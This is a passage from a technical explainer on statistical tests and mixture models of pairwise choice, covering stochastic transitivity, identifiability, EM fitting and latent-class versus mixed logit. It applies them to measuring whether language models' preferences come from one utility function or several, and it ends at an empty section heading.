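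Each noisy utility function gives a distribution over rankings, so a mixture of them does too. Random answering can also be described as a distribution over rankings, because drawing a ranking or its reverse with equal probability gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen. The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted combine Bradley–Terry components with random answers, so they obey the triangle inequality however many components they have.

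### What stochastic transitivity tests

Several other conditions extend transitivity to win rates. Suppose i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires i to beat k at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires i to beat k at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates, and strong stochastic transitivity requires i to beat k at least as often as the larger. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* used all three conditions to grade a worm's choices between odours.

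Strong transitivity holds whenever all options have the same noise. The win rate is then an increasing function of the utility gap, and because gaps add up, the gap between i and k is at least as large as either of the other two. The argument fails if the noise differs between options. Consider a Thurstonian model with these invented values:

| Option | Mean utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
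| Horse | 2 | 0.5 |
| Kayak | 1 | 0.5 |
| Parrot | 0 | 10 |

The horse beats the kayak with probability Φ(1/√0.5) ≈ 0.92, the kayak beats the parrot with probability Φ(1/√100.25) ≈ 0.54, and the horse beats the parrot with probability Φ(2/√100.25) ≈ 0.58. Strong transitivity would require the horse to beat the parrot with probability at least 0.92. A single Thurstonian utility function violates it here because the parrot's utility varies so much that the parrot often beats either of the other two.

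Chawla and colleagues reject strong transitivity for language-model choices and conclude that no single ordering with independent, identical noise can explain them. Their conclusion rules out the Bradley–Terry model but not the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each outcome its own variance. Chawla and colleagues list Thurstone's model among those that satisfy strong transitivity, but it does so only when the variances are equal.

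Weak transitivity holds even when variances are unequal. In a Thurstonian model, i beats j at least half the time exactly when i's mean is at least as high as j's, and means can't form a cycle. In the example, all three rates favour the option with the higher mean. Moderate transitivity also holds. Suppose the means of i, j and k run from highest to lowest. The win rate of i over k depends on the gap between their means divided by √(s²(i) + s²(k)). That gap is the sum of the gaps for i over j and j over k, while the square root is at most the sum of the square roots for those two pairs. The ratio for i over k is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios. A clear violation of moderate transitivity would rule out the Thurstonian model with any variances, but a violation of strong transitivity would not.

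| Condition | One utility, equal noise | One Thurstonian utility, any variances | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | Always holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Moderate transitivity | Always holds | Always holds | Can fail |
| Weak transitivity | Always holds | Always holds | Can fail |
| Triangle inequality | Always holds | Always holds | Always holds |

Choice data can pass a test higher in the table and still come from a mixture. In the mixture of two opposed rankings, all three win rates are 0.70, which satisfies even strong transitivity. Neither the Bradley–Terry nor the Thurstonian model can match those rates.

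A majority cycle whose win rates sum to no more than 2, such as Condorcet's, is the pattern that fits a mixture but not a Thurstonian utility. This difference depends on the Thurstonian assumption that noise is normally distributed. Suppose the horse's utility is 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the kayak's is 1, 6 or 8, and the parrot's is 3, 5 or 7, all drawn independently. The horse then beats the kayak, the kayak beats the parrot and the parrot beats the horse, each in five cases out of nine. An analyst could describe this as one average utility per option with non-normal noise, or as several utility functions. The analyst can use win rates to choose between these descriptions only after deciding what noise to allow.

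### Testing the limits on finite data

Observed win rates are estimates, so a table can break the triangle inequality by chance. If a language model followed Condorcet's mixture exactly and answered 20 times per pair, its observed sum would have a standard error of about 0.18 and would exceed 2 a little less than half the time. A sum of 2.7 would be nearly four standard errors above 2.

Regenwetter and colleagues test all the inequalities together. They find the distribution over rankings that gives the data the highest likelihood and compare that likelihood with the one obtained when each pair has its own unrestricted win rate. If the observed rates satisfy every inequality, the mixture fits perfectly and the two likelihoods are equal. If not, the best-fitting mixture lies on the boundary of what mixtures can produce, where the likelihood ratio statistic doesn't follow its usual chi-square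 distribution. Regenwetter and colleagues instead use a weighted average of chi-square distributions, with weights that depend on the shape of the boundary near the best fit.

They developed this test because of an experiment the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Eight students chose between five gambles, 20 times for each of the ten pairs, with unrelated gambles in between to stop them remembering their earlier answers. The gambles ranged in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky expected people to take the larger prize when the difference in probability was small and the likelier gamble when it was large, which produces a cycle. He treated violations of weak stochastic transitivity as evidence of intransitive preferences, and researchers have cited the result hundreds of times.

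In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with the correct statistical distribution, and only one violation of weak transitivity remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues also object to weak transitivity as a criterion, because a person who moves between transitive rankings can violate it, as Condorcet's example shows. They applied the triangle inequalities to 107 datasets, each with choices from many people. Twelve violated the inequalities, only four of them significantly at the 5% level, which is about as many as chance would produce. They reached the same conclusion about the experiments on individuals, including Tversky's. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports the same kind of test on people with brain damage, who made 15 choices for each pair from a set of five items. As the title indicates, a person's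 preferences can vary between occasions without being intransitive on any of them.

The triangle inequalities are a fairly strict test, so data are unlikely to pass just because the test is lenient. With three options, they allow two thirds of all possible combinations of win rates, while weak transitivity allows three quarters. With five options, weak transitivity allows only about 12%, and Regenwetter and colleagues report that the triangle inequalities allow less. A rejection is hard to interpret because forced choice prevents people from expressing indifference. The model therefore assumes strict rankings, and a rejection may mean that this assumption is wrong rather than that preferences are intransitive.

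A more serious weakness is that the test uses only the win rate of each pair. Suppose a language model answers all three questions in each conversation. In half the conversations it chooses the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the parrot and the parrot over the horse, and in the other half it gives the reverse of all three answers. Every win rate is 0.5 and the sum is 1.5, which is within the limits, although the answers are intransitive in every conversation. An analyst could see the cycles by keeping the answers from each conversation together.

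Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, test McFadden and Richter's condition without writing out any inequalities. They developed the method for household spending data, but its logic also applies to choices between pairs of options. The analyst builds a matrix in which each column lists the choices implied by one ranking. A mixture of rankings can produce a set of choice rates only if some non-negative weighting of the columns reproduces them. The test measures the distance between the observed rates and the nearest rates a mixture can produce, then simulates how large that distance would be from sampling error alone.

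The simulation needs an adjustment when the nearest mixture gives some rankings no weight, because small errors then have lopsided effects. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) first refits the mixture with a small minimum weight on every ranking, equal to √(log N / N) divided by the number of rankings, where N is the sample size. The simulated data sets are then centered on this adjusted fit. Eight options have 40,320 rankings, far fewer than the 488 million inequalities, but ten have more than 3.6 million.

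### Different mixtures with the same win rates

Even when a mixture fits, other mixtures may produce the same win rates. A language model that splits evenly on every pair of three options may be drawing all six rankings equally often, or only the order horse, kayak, parrot and its reverse, half the time each. Similarly, all three win rates are 0.70 in the 70/30 example, where the language model follows horse, kayak, parrot 70% of the time and the reverse 30% of the time. They are also 0.70 if it never follows the reverse, but follows horse, kayak, parrot 40% of the time and each of the other four rankings 15% of the time.

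A three-way question would tell these mixtures apart, because the language model would pick the horse 70% of the time under the two opposed rankings and 55% under the broader mixture. For three options, the choice rates from every menu fix the weight of every ranking, as the Block–Marschak calculation showed. The rates from pairs alone also fix the weights at the boundary, where they sum to exactly 2 around a cycle. Only the three rankings that make two of the cyclic choices can then have any weight, and the rates determine each one's share.

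With four options, even the choice rates from every menu may not identify the mixture of rankings that produced them. Suppose a language model always prefers a horse or a donkey to a kayak or a canoe. Half its answers follow the ranking horse, donkey, kayak, canoe, and the other half follow donkey, horse, canoe, kayak. Swapping the kayak and the canoe in both rankings leaves the choice rates on every menu unchanged, because the model still splits evenly between the two animals and between the two boats. But the two mixtures have no ranking in common. In the first, the ranking that puts the horse above the donkey also puts the kayak above the canoe, while in the second it puts the canoe above the kayak.

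Restricting the possible utility functions sometimes leaves only one mixture that fits the choices. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites Gul and Pesendorfer's 2006 result that choice rates between lotteries determine the distribution over preferences if every preference in the mixture follows expected utility theory, which values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. It finds that this also holds for disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to prizes worse than they expected. But *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that uniqueness fails for several broader families of preferences, and that the same choices can fit both a mixture of expected-utility preferences and a mixture of preferences that violate expected utility theory. A unique answer therefore depends on a restriction that may be impossible to confirm from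 the choices.

When restrictions are hard to defend, more informative data can help distinguish the mixtures. If a language model keeps one ranking throughout a conversation, a researcher can ask it to choose between the horse and the donkey, then between the kayak and the canoe, and record which answers occur together. Under one mixture, the model always chooses the kayak in conversations where it chooses the horse. Under the other, it always chooses the canoe in those conversations. If the model draws a new ranking for every answer, the two answers are independent and the mixtures remain indistinguishable.

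## How is a mixture estimated, and when can its components be recovered?

Mixtures that produce identical win rates can still differ in which answers occur together, as in the example of the horse, the donkey, the kayak and the canoe. To use that information, an analyst has to decide in advance which answers came from the same component. This choice of panel unit changes the likelihood and limits which components the analyst can recover.

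### Two likelihoods for the same answers

In surveys of people, econometricians often fit a latent-class logit, a mixture in which each person belongs to one of K classes for the whole survey. If a person gives the answers y₁ to y_T, their joint probability is

w₁ P₁(y₁) P₁(y₂) … P₁(y_T) + … + w_K P_K(y₁) P_K(y₂) … P_K(y_T).

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all people. When the choices come from a language model, each conversation can take the place of a person.

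Suppose one component scores the horse 1, the kayak 0 and the parrot −1, and another has the opposite scores. Each has weight 0.5. In one conversation, the language model picks the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the parrot, and the horse over the parrot. The first set of scores gives these answers a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or 0.47, and the opposite set gives them 0.009. The mixture's probability is the average of the two, 0.24.

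If the language model instead draws a component afresh for each answer, the averaging happens before the multiplication. Each answer then has probability 0.5, and the three together have probability 0.125. The log-likelihood of the whole data set becomes

Σ a(i,j) log[ w₁ P₁(i over j) + … + w_K P_K(i over j) ],

where a(i,j) is the number of times the language model chose i over j, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Chawla and colleagues use this form. It depends on the data only through the win counts. Two data sets with the same counts get the same likelihood from every mixture, even if the answers within a conversation always agree in one data set and are unrelated in the other.

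### Fitting the mixture step by step

If the analyst knew which component produced each conversation, fitting the mixture would take K separate Bradley–Terry fits. The expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM, replaces the missing knowledge with probabilities and improves them in rounds:

1. Choose starting weights, and starting scores for every component.
2. For each conversation, multiply each component's weight by the probability it gives to the answers, and divide by the total over all components. The results are the class probabilities.
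3. Refit each component's scores to all the conversations, counting each conversation in proportion to its class probability for that component.
4. Set each component's weight to the average of its class probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the log-likelihood stops rising.

In 60 of 100 invented conversations, the language model gives the three answers above, and in the other 40 it gives the reverse of all three. If the fit starts from the two opposed sets of scores with equal weights, the class probability of the first component is 0.98 for each of the 60 conversations and 0.02 for each of the 40. Weighted by these probabilities, the data used to refit that component contain about 58.9 wins for the horse over the kayak and 0.7 losses. The component's new weight is 0.596. In later rounds the scores move further apart and the weight approaches 0.6. Because the invented answers contain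 no noise, the scores would grow without limit unless the analyst penalised large values.

Recovering the components depends heavily on the number of answers per conversation. A single answer, such as horse over kayak, would raise the class probability only from 0.5 to 0.73. Step 2 would then sort the conversations poorly, and the refits in step 3 would mix answers from both components.

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit even though a better one exists elsewhere. In the extreme case, both components start with the same scores. Every class probability then equals the component's weight, both refits give the same result, and the algorithm returns the single-utility fit however strongly the answers cluster. Analysts therefore run EM from many random starting points and keep the fit with the highest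 likelihood. Too few restarts bias the comparison towards one utility function, because the reported mixture fit is then worse than the best one possible.

EM can also be slow. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, used full rankings to compare a variant of EM with a method that matches summary frequencies, such as how often each option comes first. For two components, the frequency-matching method ran much faster on simulated data and was about as accurate.

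The numbering of the components is arbitrary. Exchanging the weights and scores of two components leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a mixture with five distinct components has 120 equivalent labelings. This is harmless for a single best fit, but it causes a problem called label switching in Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible parameter values. If component 1 favours the horse in half of the sampled values and the kayak in the other half, its average scores describe neither utility function.

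Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures with a Bayesian sampler that ran four chains, each a separate random walk through the parameter values. They then matched the components across chains with an algorithm that finds the best overall pairing. Four of the 29 fits still failed the researchers' convergence checks, so the weights and scores from those four are less reliable.

### Opposite rankings and indifference

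No estimation method can distinguish mixtures that predict the same data. If a language model randomly picks one of two rankings for each answer, with equal chances of horse over kayak over parrot and the reverse, each option beats each other option half the time. An indifferent model that answers at random gives the same win rates, so no number of answers can separate the two cases.

Now suppose the language model answers all three questions under the same draw.

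| Answers given together | Opposite rankings | Indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak, kayak over parrot, horse over parrot | 50% | 12.5% |
| The reverse of all three | 50% | 12.5% |
| Each of the six other combinations | 0% | 12.5% |

One conversation with any combination other than the first two rules out the opposite rankings. If the language model were indifferent, five conversations would all show one of those two combinations only about once in a thousand attempts.

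When the choices within each component are noisy, it takes more conversations to distinguish the mixture from indifference. With scores of 1, 0 and −1 in one component and their opposites in the other, the language model ranks the kayak between the other two options in its first two answers (horse against kayak, kayak against parrot) in 61% of conversations, compared with 50% under indifference. That difference reaches two standard errors after about 90 conversations.

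### What the identifiability theorems cover

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always imply different probabilities for the data, apart from relabeling the components. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, studied the hardest case, in which the analyst knows only the pairwise win rates. They proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry components over at least five options is generically identifiable, which means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception.

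Counting unknowns and equations suggests why the theorem needs five options. Two components over four options have seven unknowns (three score gaps each and one weight) but only six win rates. With five options there are nine unknowns and ten rates. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote them as polynomials and used a result from algebraic geometry. Under conditions that they verified, the number of solutions is the same for almost all parameter values, so they only had to count the solutions for one suitable example. Using computer algebra, they found exactly two, the true mixture and the same mixture with its components relabeled. Each further option adds equations that are linear in its two unknown scores, which extends the proof to any larger set.

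Opposite rankings are among the exceptions. An equal mixture of any set of scores and its negative gives a win rate of 0.5 on every pair, however many options there are. Zhang and colleagues suggest that analysts can reasonably assume such cases don't occur. But their theorem assumes exact probabilities, and with finite data, cases close to these are also a problem. If the two opposed rankings have weights of 0.51 and 0.49, every win rate is 0.51 or 0.49. An estimate from twenty answers has a standard error of 0.11, which is too large to distinguish these rates from 0.5.

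Full rankings carry more information than win rates, because all the comparisons in a ranking come from one component. The usual model for them is the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the places from the top and applies the logit rule to the remaining options each time. Even so, a full ranking of three options cannot identify two components. Consider two mixtures in which the kayak and the parrot always have equal scores:

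| | Chance that the horse comes first in each component | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| One mixture | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Another mixture | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Both mixtures put the horse first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. Since the other two options are interchangeable, they give the same probability to all six rankings. This is a small case of a construction by Zhao and colleagues, who proved that a Plackett–Luce mixture of k components is not identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer options. With four options, a mixture of two components is always identifiable.

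For larger mixtures, they proved generic identifiability with m ≥ 6 options and at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! components. This allows two components with six options, six with eight, and 24 with ten. With eight options, however, mixtures of more than four components are not strictly identifiable, so for some parameter values a second mixture fits equally well.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a study by Gormley and Murphy, who fitted four components to votes in an Irish election with five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. Four components are strictly identifiable only with at least eight options, and the generic theorem applies only with at least six, so another set of blocs might have exactly the same likelihood.

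| Data | Components | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates of pairs | 2 | 5 or more | Identifiable for almost all parameters (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Choices from menus of three | 2 | 4 or more | Identifiable for almost all parameters (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Full rankings | 2 | 4 or more | Identifiable for all parameters (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Full rankings | k | 2k − 1 or fewer | Not identifiable (Zhao and colleagues) |

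Zhang and colleagues leave open whether three or more Bradley–Terry components can be recovered from pair data alone. Chawla and colleagues allow up to five components on 50 options. Their setup has far more win rates than scores and weights to estimate, but neither theorem above covers this case.

Their model also gives each component k its own rate α(k) of answering at random, which creates an ambiguity that more data cannot remove. The win rates depend on a component's weight and random rate only through w(k) × (1 − α(k)), the share of all answers that follow its scores. Suppose two components have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and answer at random 50% and 25% of the time. Then 30% of all answers follow each component's scores, and the remaining 40% are random. If the components kept the same scores but had equal weights and each answered at random 40% of the time, the win rates would be exactly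 the same. Only the prior distributions can favour one description over the other. The ambiguity is small when few answers are random, because a weight cannot shift by more than the total random share.

Chawla and colleagues tested their procedure by simulating data from their own model and trying to recover the parameters. With one component, the fitted and true scores matched almost perfectly. In an example with five components, the correlation was 0.95. Most of the error was in the components with the least weight, and the fits consistently underestimated the rates of random answering. Across the simulations, recovery failed when many components had similar scores and when random answers dominated. Chawla and colleagues report faithful recovery for up to four components, although the simulated data sets had one, two, three or five. These tests measure how well the method works when its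 assumptions hold, including the assumption of a new draw for every comparison.

### What the panel unit is for a language model

A person has one memory and one history, so a person is a natural panel unit. For a language model, candidates for the unit include a single answer, a conversation, a prompt and a persona. The same network produces all of them, and separate conversations share no information unless a developer has added a memory.

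Given the same text, a language model computes the same next-token probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. Randomness enters when the software samples from them. A randomly drawn component can therefore persist from one answer to another only through sampled text that both answers follow. Mazeika and colleagues asked for only a letter, so each answer was one sampled token with no sampled text before it. To say that such a model draws a utility function and then an answer is to redescribe one random draw of a letter. That description may predict win rates well, but there is no second answer from the same draw to test it against.

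Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. One sample of reasoning may stress animal welfare and another may stress cost, and the answer then depends on which one the model produced. The same component could therefore persist across answers that share a sample of reasoning. But Chawla and colleagues generated every answer separately, with or without reasoning, so no two answers in their data share a sample, and the natural assumption is that a component is drawn anew for each comparison.

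Prompts and personas are different because the researcher writes them, so they are observed contexts. A latent class is useful here only if there are many prompts and the analyst suspects they fall into a few groups. The four wordings Chawla and colleagues used are too few to estimate the weights of several groups.

The choice of unit also changes what a fitted component means. Suppose a language model draws one of two opposed rankings afresh for every answer. Its answers within a conversation are then independent, so if the analyst treats the conversation as the unit, a single indifferent respondent will fit the data as well as two classes. A panel model can therefore show whether a utility function persists within a unit, but finding only one class does not rule out a mixture that changes from answer to answer.

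### Blocks of questions and the influence of earlier answers

Fifty options make too many pairs to cover comfortably in one conversation. Researchers who want several answers from one draw can use a block design, which divides the pairs into small sets and asks the language model about each set in a separate conversation. A balanced design shows every pair equally often. With 49 options, for instance, 392 blocks of three options can cover all 1,176 pairs exactly once, and researchers can check whether the three answers in each block are consistent with a ranking.

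Balanced blocks can still be uninformative. In the example of the two animals and the two boats, the mixtures differ only in whether choosing horse over donkey goes with choosing kayak over canoe. A block of three options never contains both pairs, so answers to such blocks alone could not distinguish the mixtures. Some blocks have to combine pairs that share no option. More answers per block also help. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method Zhao and colleagues used for their generic theorem relies on at least three comparisons from the same component.

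Blocks create a difficulty because the language model reads its earlier answers before each new question. Suppose a language model is indifferent between the horse, the kayak and the parrot but avoids contradicting itself. It answers at random when asked about horse and kayak, and again when asked about kayak and parrot. When asked about horse and parrot, it gives the answer implied by the first two, if there is one, and otherwise answers at random. It never produces a cycle. The ranking horse, kayak, parrot and its reverse each appear in 25% of conversations, and the other four rankings appear in 12.5% each. An analyst who fitted a latent-class model might report two opposed utility functions, even though the language model has no preference among the options.

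Changing the order of the questions exposes the problem. If the language model compares the horse with the kayak, then the horse with the parrot, and then the kayak with the parrot, the two rankings with 25% each become kayak, horse, parrot and its reverse. If a component were drawn at the start of the conversation and the answers did not influence each other, the joint frequencies would be the same for every order.

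A researcher can also remove this influence by branching, which means sampling one passage of reasoning, copying it, and putting each question to a separate copy. All the answers then share the passage, but none can influence another. Smolin and Wilder (2026) used such a design in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* to study beliefs instead of preferences. They considered whether a belief resides in the whole network, in one instance of it (the network together with the text it has read so far), or in an intermediate unit such as a persona.

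In one experiment, two language models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about an unknown fact, such as whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case, five passages of reasoning were sampled, then several probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variance between estimates for the same case came from differences between passages. If all instances shared a single belief and added only independent noise, none of the variance would have come from differences between passages.

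Smolin and Wilder then asked 16 questions after each passage, three about probabilities and 13 about decisions, and used one set of answers to predict the other. Answers given after the same passage generally predicted better than those given after a different passage about the same case. Answers from a different passage still predicted better than chance, so part of the belief was common to all instances. The statistical model may therefore need two levels, one shared across conversations and one drawn anew in each.

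The same design would work for choices between options, with a passage about what makes a good gift followed by separate questions about horses, kayaks and parrots. The instruction to reason could create differences that would not appear in direct answers, so the fitted components would describe the language model under that instruction. Clustering by passage could arise from either a continuous spread of utilities or a few distinct utility functions.

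## Are the differences a few distinct types or a continuous spread?

When answers cluster by conversation, utilities probably differ between conversations, but the clustering does not show that there are only two or three utility functions. The weight a language model's choices give to animals could vary by degrees, with most conversations near an average and fewer towards either extreme. The mixed logit is a standard econometric model for this kind of continuous variation, and a model with a few classes should outperform it before anyone calls those classes types.

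### Tastes that vary by degrees

In a mixed logit, the utility of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes, and the weights follow a probability distribution. If xᵢ lists the attributes of option i, β is the list of weights (the tastes), and f is their density, then

P(i) = ∫ [ exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ) ] f(β) dβ.

A mixed logit model averages logit probabilities over a continuous distribution f of tastes β, while a latent-class model averages them over a short list of tastes. The analyst usually assumes a shape for f, such as a normal distribution, and estimates its mean and spread. When β is drawn once for a whole conversation, the model multiplies the probabilities of the answers in that conversation before averaging over β.

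Suppose a researcher asks a language model five questions in each conversation, each a choice between an animal and a boat, and earlier answers don't influence later ones. Let β be the extra utility of an animal over a boat, so the model picks the animal with probability σ(β). Across conversations, β varies continuously, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so there are no distinct types.

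The integral has no closed form, so analysts maximise a simulated likelihood:

1. Choose trial values for the mean and spread of β.
2. Draw many values of β from that distribution for each conversation.
3. For each draw, multiply together the probabilities of the answers in the conversation.
4. Average these products over the draws, take the logarithm, and add up the results for all conversations.
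5. Adjust the mean and spread, reusing the same underlying random numbers, until the total stops rising.

For a conversation with five animal choices, draws of −1, 0.5 and 2 give products of 0.001, 0.093 and 0.530. Their average is 0.21, and the exact value is 0.19. Real applications need many more draws. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) used 5,000 per person.

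### A model that can imitate almost anything

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logits can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired, under certain assumptions. The theorem assumes that utility is bounded and continuous, that observed attributes lie in a closed, bounded range, that menus have a maximum size and contain distinct options, that unobserved influences vary continuously, and that ties have probability zero. The proof approximates the true utility with a polynomial in the attributes, then adds Gumbel noise scaled down until it barely affects the choice probabilities. Given the random coefficients, choices then follow a logit, and averaging over the coefficients gives a mixed logit.

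Some mixed logit will fit whether the tastes behind the choices form one bell curve, three clusters or something else, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular structure. It rules out only behaviour that no random utility model allows. A latent-class model is itself a mixed logit whose taste distribution has all its weight on a few points, as McFadden and Train note. Finding out whether tastes are discrete or continuous therefore requires comparing specific distributions, and the answer depends on which ones the analyst compares.

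The theorem also does not show which distribution to use, and Train later called it only an existence proof. It assumes the analyst can add polynomial terms, while many applied models use only the raw attributes. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) gives the exact condition for the approximation to work with a fixed, finite set of options. The condition is that no option's list of attributes is a weighted average of the others', where the weights sum to one but may be negative. In general, the number of attributes must be at least the number of options minus one.

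Suppose utility is linear in price, the only attribute, and the kayak's price is halfway between the parrot's and the horse's. The difference between the kayak's utility and the average of the other two is then the same for every taste for price. Noise aside, the kayak can't be the best option in some draws and the worst in others. In a data set with four DVDs and two attributes, *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* found that a mixed logit with linear utility could not closely approximate half of all rankings. The 480 hotel rooms that Reusens and colleagues described with seven attributes would also break the condition. A model with a separate score for every option, like the one Chawla and colleagues used, satisfies it.

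### Two classes where there are none

The example with animals and boats shows how easily a bell curve can be mistaken for two types. An analyst could fit one fixed utility (β = 0 here) or two equally weighted classes with opposite tastes, which fit best at β of about 1.42 and −1.42. The table shows how often each model predicts a given split between animals and boats, in either direction, over the five answers.

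| Split of five answers | True bell curve | Two classes | One fixed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 38.8% | 33.9% | 6.3% |
| 4 to 1 | 32.2% | 41.5% | 31.3% |
| 3 to 2 | 29.0% | 24.6% | 62.5% |

With 100 conversations, the two-class model beats the fixed-utility model by about 48 points of log-likelihood on average, enough to outweigh any reasonable penalty for its extra parameters. The bell-curve model, which is the true model here, beats the fixed-utility model by about 50 points, so it leads the two-class model by only about 2. Widening that lead to 10 points would take more than 500 conversations.

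Two other signs of distinct types are just as misleading. The two-class model assigns conversations to their likelier class with an average probability of 94%, even though no classes exist. A histogram of the share of animal choices in each conversation would also have two peaks, near 2% and 98%, if the researcher asked hundreds of questions per conversation. This is because the logistic function pushes the shares for all strong tastes towards 0% or 100%. The distribution of the underlying taste still has a single peak at zero.

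With only three questions per conversation, the two models would be indistinguishable, because classes at 1.48 and −1.48 give every pattern of three answers exactly the same probability as the bell curve does. More generally, for repeated questions of the same kind, K classes can exactly reproduce the answer probabilities from any spread of tastes if each conversation has at most 2K − 1 answers.

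Heckman and Singer used this flexibility in 1984 to study how long spells such as unemployment last. They didn't want their results to depend on an assumed distribution of unobserved differences between people, so they estimated a small number of points and weights instead. Used this way, the points are a convenient approximation to an unknown distribution and don't imply that the population contains that many kinds of people.

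### Tastes that come in bundles

In a latent class model, each class has a fixed value for every taste. If one class cares about price and the other about quality, a two-class model cannot represent someone who cares about both. *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity* (Hancock and Buckell, 2025) compares this with a discrete mixture, in which each taste has its own short list of values and every combination can occur. Six tastes with two values each give 64 combinations. The standard discrete mixture assumes that the tastes are independent. The generalised version adds parameters that make particular combinations more likely, so it includes both of the other models as special cases.

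One thousand simulated respondents chose between drugs that differed in price and quality. The share of respondents who were sensitive to exactly one of the two varied across simulations, and the rest were sensitive to both or neither. The table gives log-likelihoods, where values closer to zero are better.

| Sensitive to exactly one attribute | Two latent classes | Discrete mixture | Generalised version |
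|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10,264 | −10,073 | −10,058 |
| 90% | −10,152 | −10,111 | −9,996 |
| 100% | −10,060 | −10,102 | −10,042 |

The latent classes beat the standard discrete mixture only when every respondent fitted one of the two profiles. When 10% did not, the discrete mixture was ahead by 41 points. The gap was much larger when 2,031 American smokers each answered 12 questions about choosing between cigarettes and e-cigarettes. Two latent classes reached −33,323 with 18 parameters, the discrete mixture reached −29,716 with 22, and the generalised version reached −28,964 with 24.

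An earlier analysis of a second data set, of smokers with little interest in quitting, found two classes, labelled "switchers" and "non-switchers". Hancock and Buckell doubt those labels because models with more combinations of tastes fitted better. Their results mainly show that two classes were too few, since a latent-class model with enough classes can also represent all of those combinations. They had not finished optimising the models for this data set and left the comparison with mixed logits for later work.

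The same problem could affect the scores fitted to a language model. Suppose that when a model chooses whom a runaway car should sacrifice, the weights it gives to age and occupation each take one of two values, independently. A Bradley–Terry mixture would need four components to describe this, and a reader might mistake them for four moral outlooks, though only two weights vary.

### Classes with a spread inside them

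A latent-class mixed logit combines the two approaches. Each class has its own continuous distribution of tastes, so the probability of a set of answers is a weighted sum of integrals. The model reduces to a latent-class model if tastes don't vary within any class, and to a mixed logit if there is only one class. An analyst can therefore test whether a second class still improves the fit once tastes vary within the first.

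A second class that improves the fit may not be a distinct type. The sum of two bell curves with equal weights and equal standard deviations has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. If the means are closer, the sum has a single flattened hump.

*Preference-based Segments from Mixed Logit, Latent Class, and Latent Class Mixed Logit* (Campos-Requena and Vásquez-Lavin, 2025) is a Monte Carlo study of how accurately the three models recover consumer segments, using simulated data where the true segments are known. The latent-class logit was the most accurate only when there were two segments. With more varied preferences, both the latent-class logit and the hybrid worked better when segments were formed from each consumer's taste distribution, estimated from that consumer's own choices, than when the model's predicted classes were used. The study is about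 finding segments, so it offers little help with deciding whether there are any.

Real human choices have favoured a continuous spread in at least two cases. Hess and van Cranenburgh fitted several models to 11,022 trips by 373 travellers, who chose among six modes of transport, and to choices between COVID-19 vaccines by 2,147 people in the United Kingdom. They fitted each model twice, once assuming that a person's tastes stay the same across all their choices and once treating every choice separately. The table gives average log-likelihoods over five subsets of the data, each with a fifth of the people left out.

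| Model | Trips, stable tastes | Trips, separate choices | Vaccines, stable tastes | Vaccines, separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation in tastes | −3,236 | −3,236 | −11,059 | −11,059 |
| Three classes | −2,552 | −2,979 | −9,780 | −10,836 |
| Continuous spread | −2,251 | −3,121 | −9,584 | −10,892 |

When the models treated tastes as stable across choices, three classes beat one fixed utility by 684 points on the trips and 1,279 on the vaccines. A continuous spread beat the classes by another 301 and 196 points, with fewer parameters (22 against 44 for the trips and 25 against 39 for the vaccines), so the classes' advantage over one utility does not show that there are three distinct types. When the models treated each choice separately, the classes fitted better than the continuous spread, though with the same extra parameters. Evidence about the spread is weak in that case,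 because it comes only from the shape of single-choice probabilities. Most language-model data are of this kind, since researchers usually generate each answer separately.

Keeping conversations together gives stronger evidence, but it can make the fitted spread of tastes too wide. Hess and van Cranenburgh show that this happens when habit makes a person's choices resemble each other. It would also happen if a language model matched its answers to earlier ones in the same conversation.

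### The missing comparison for language models

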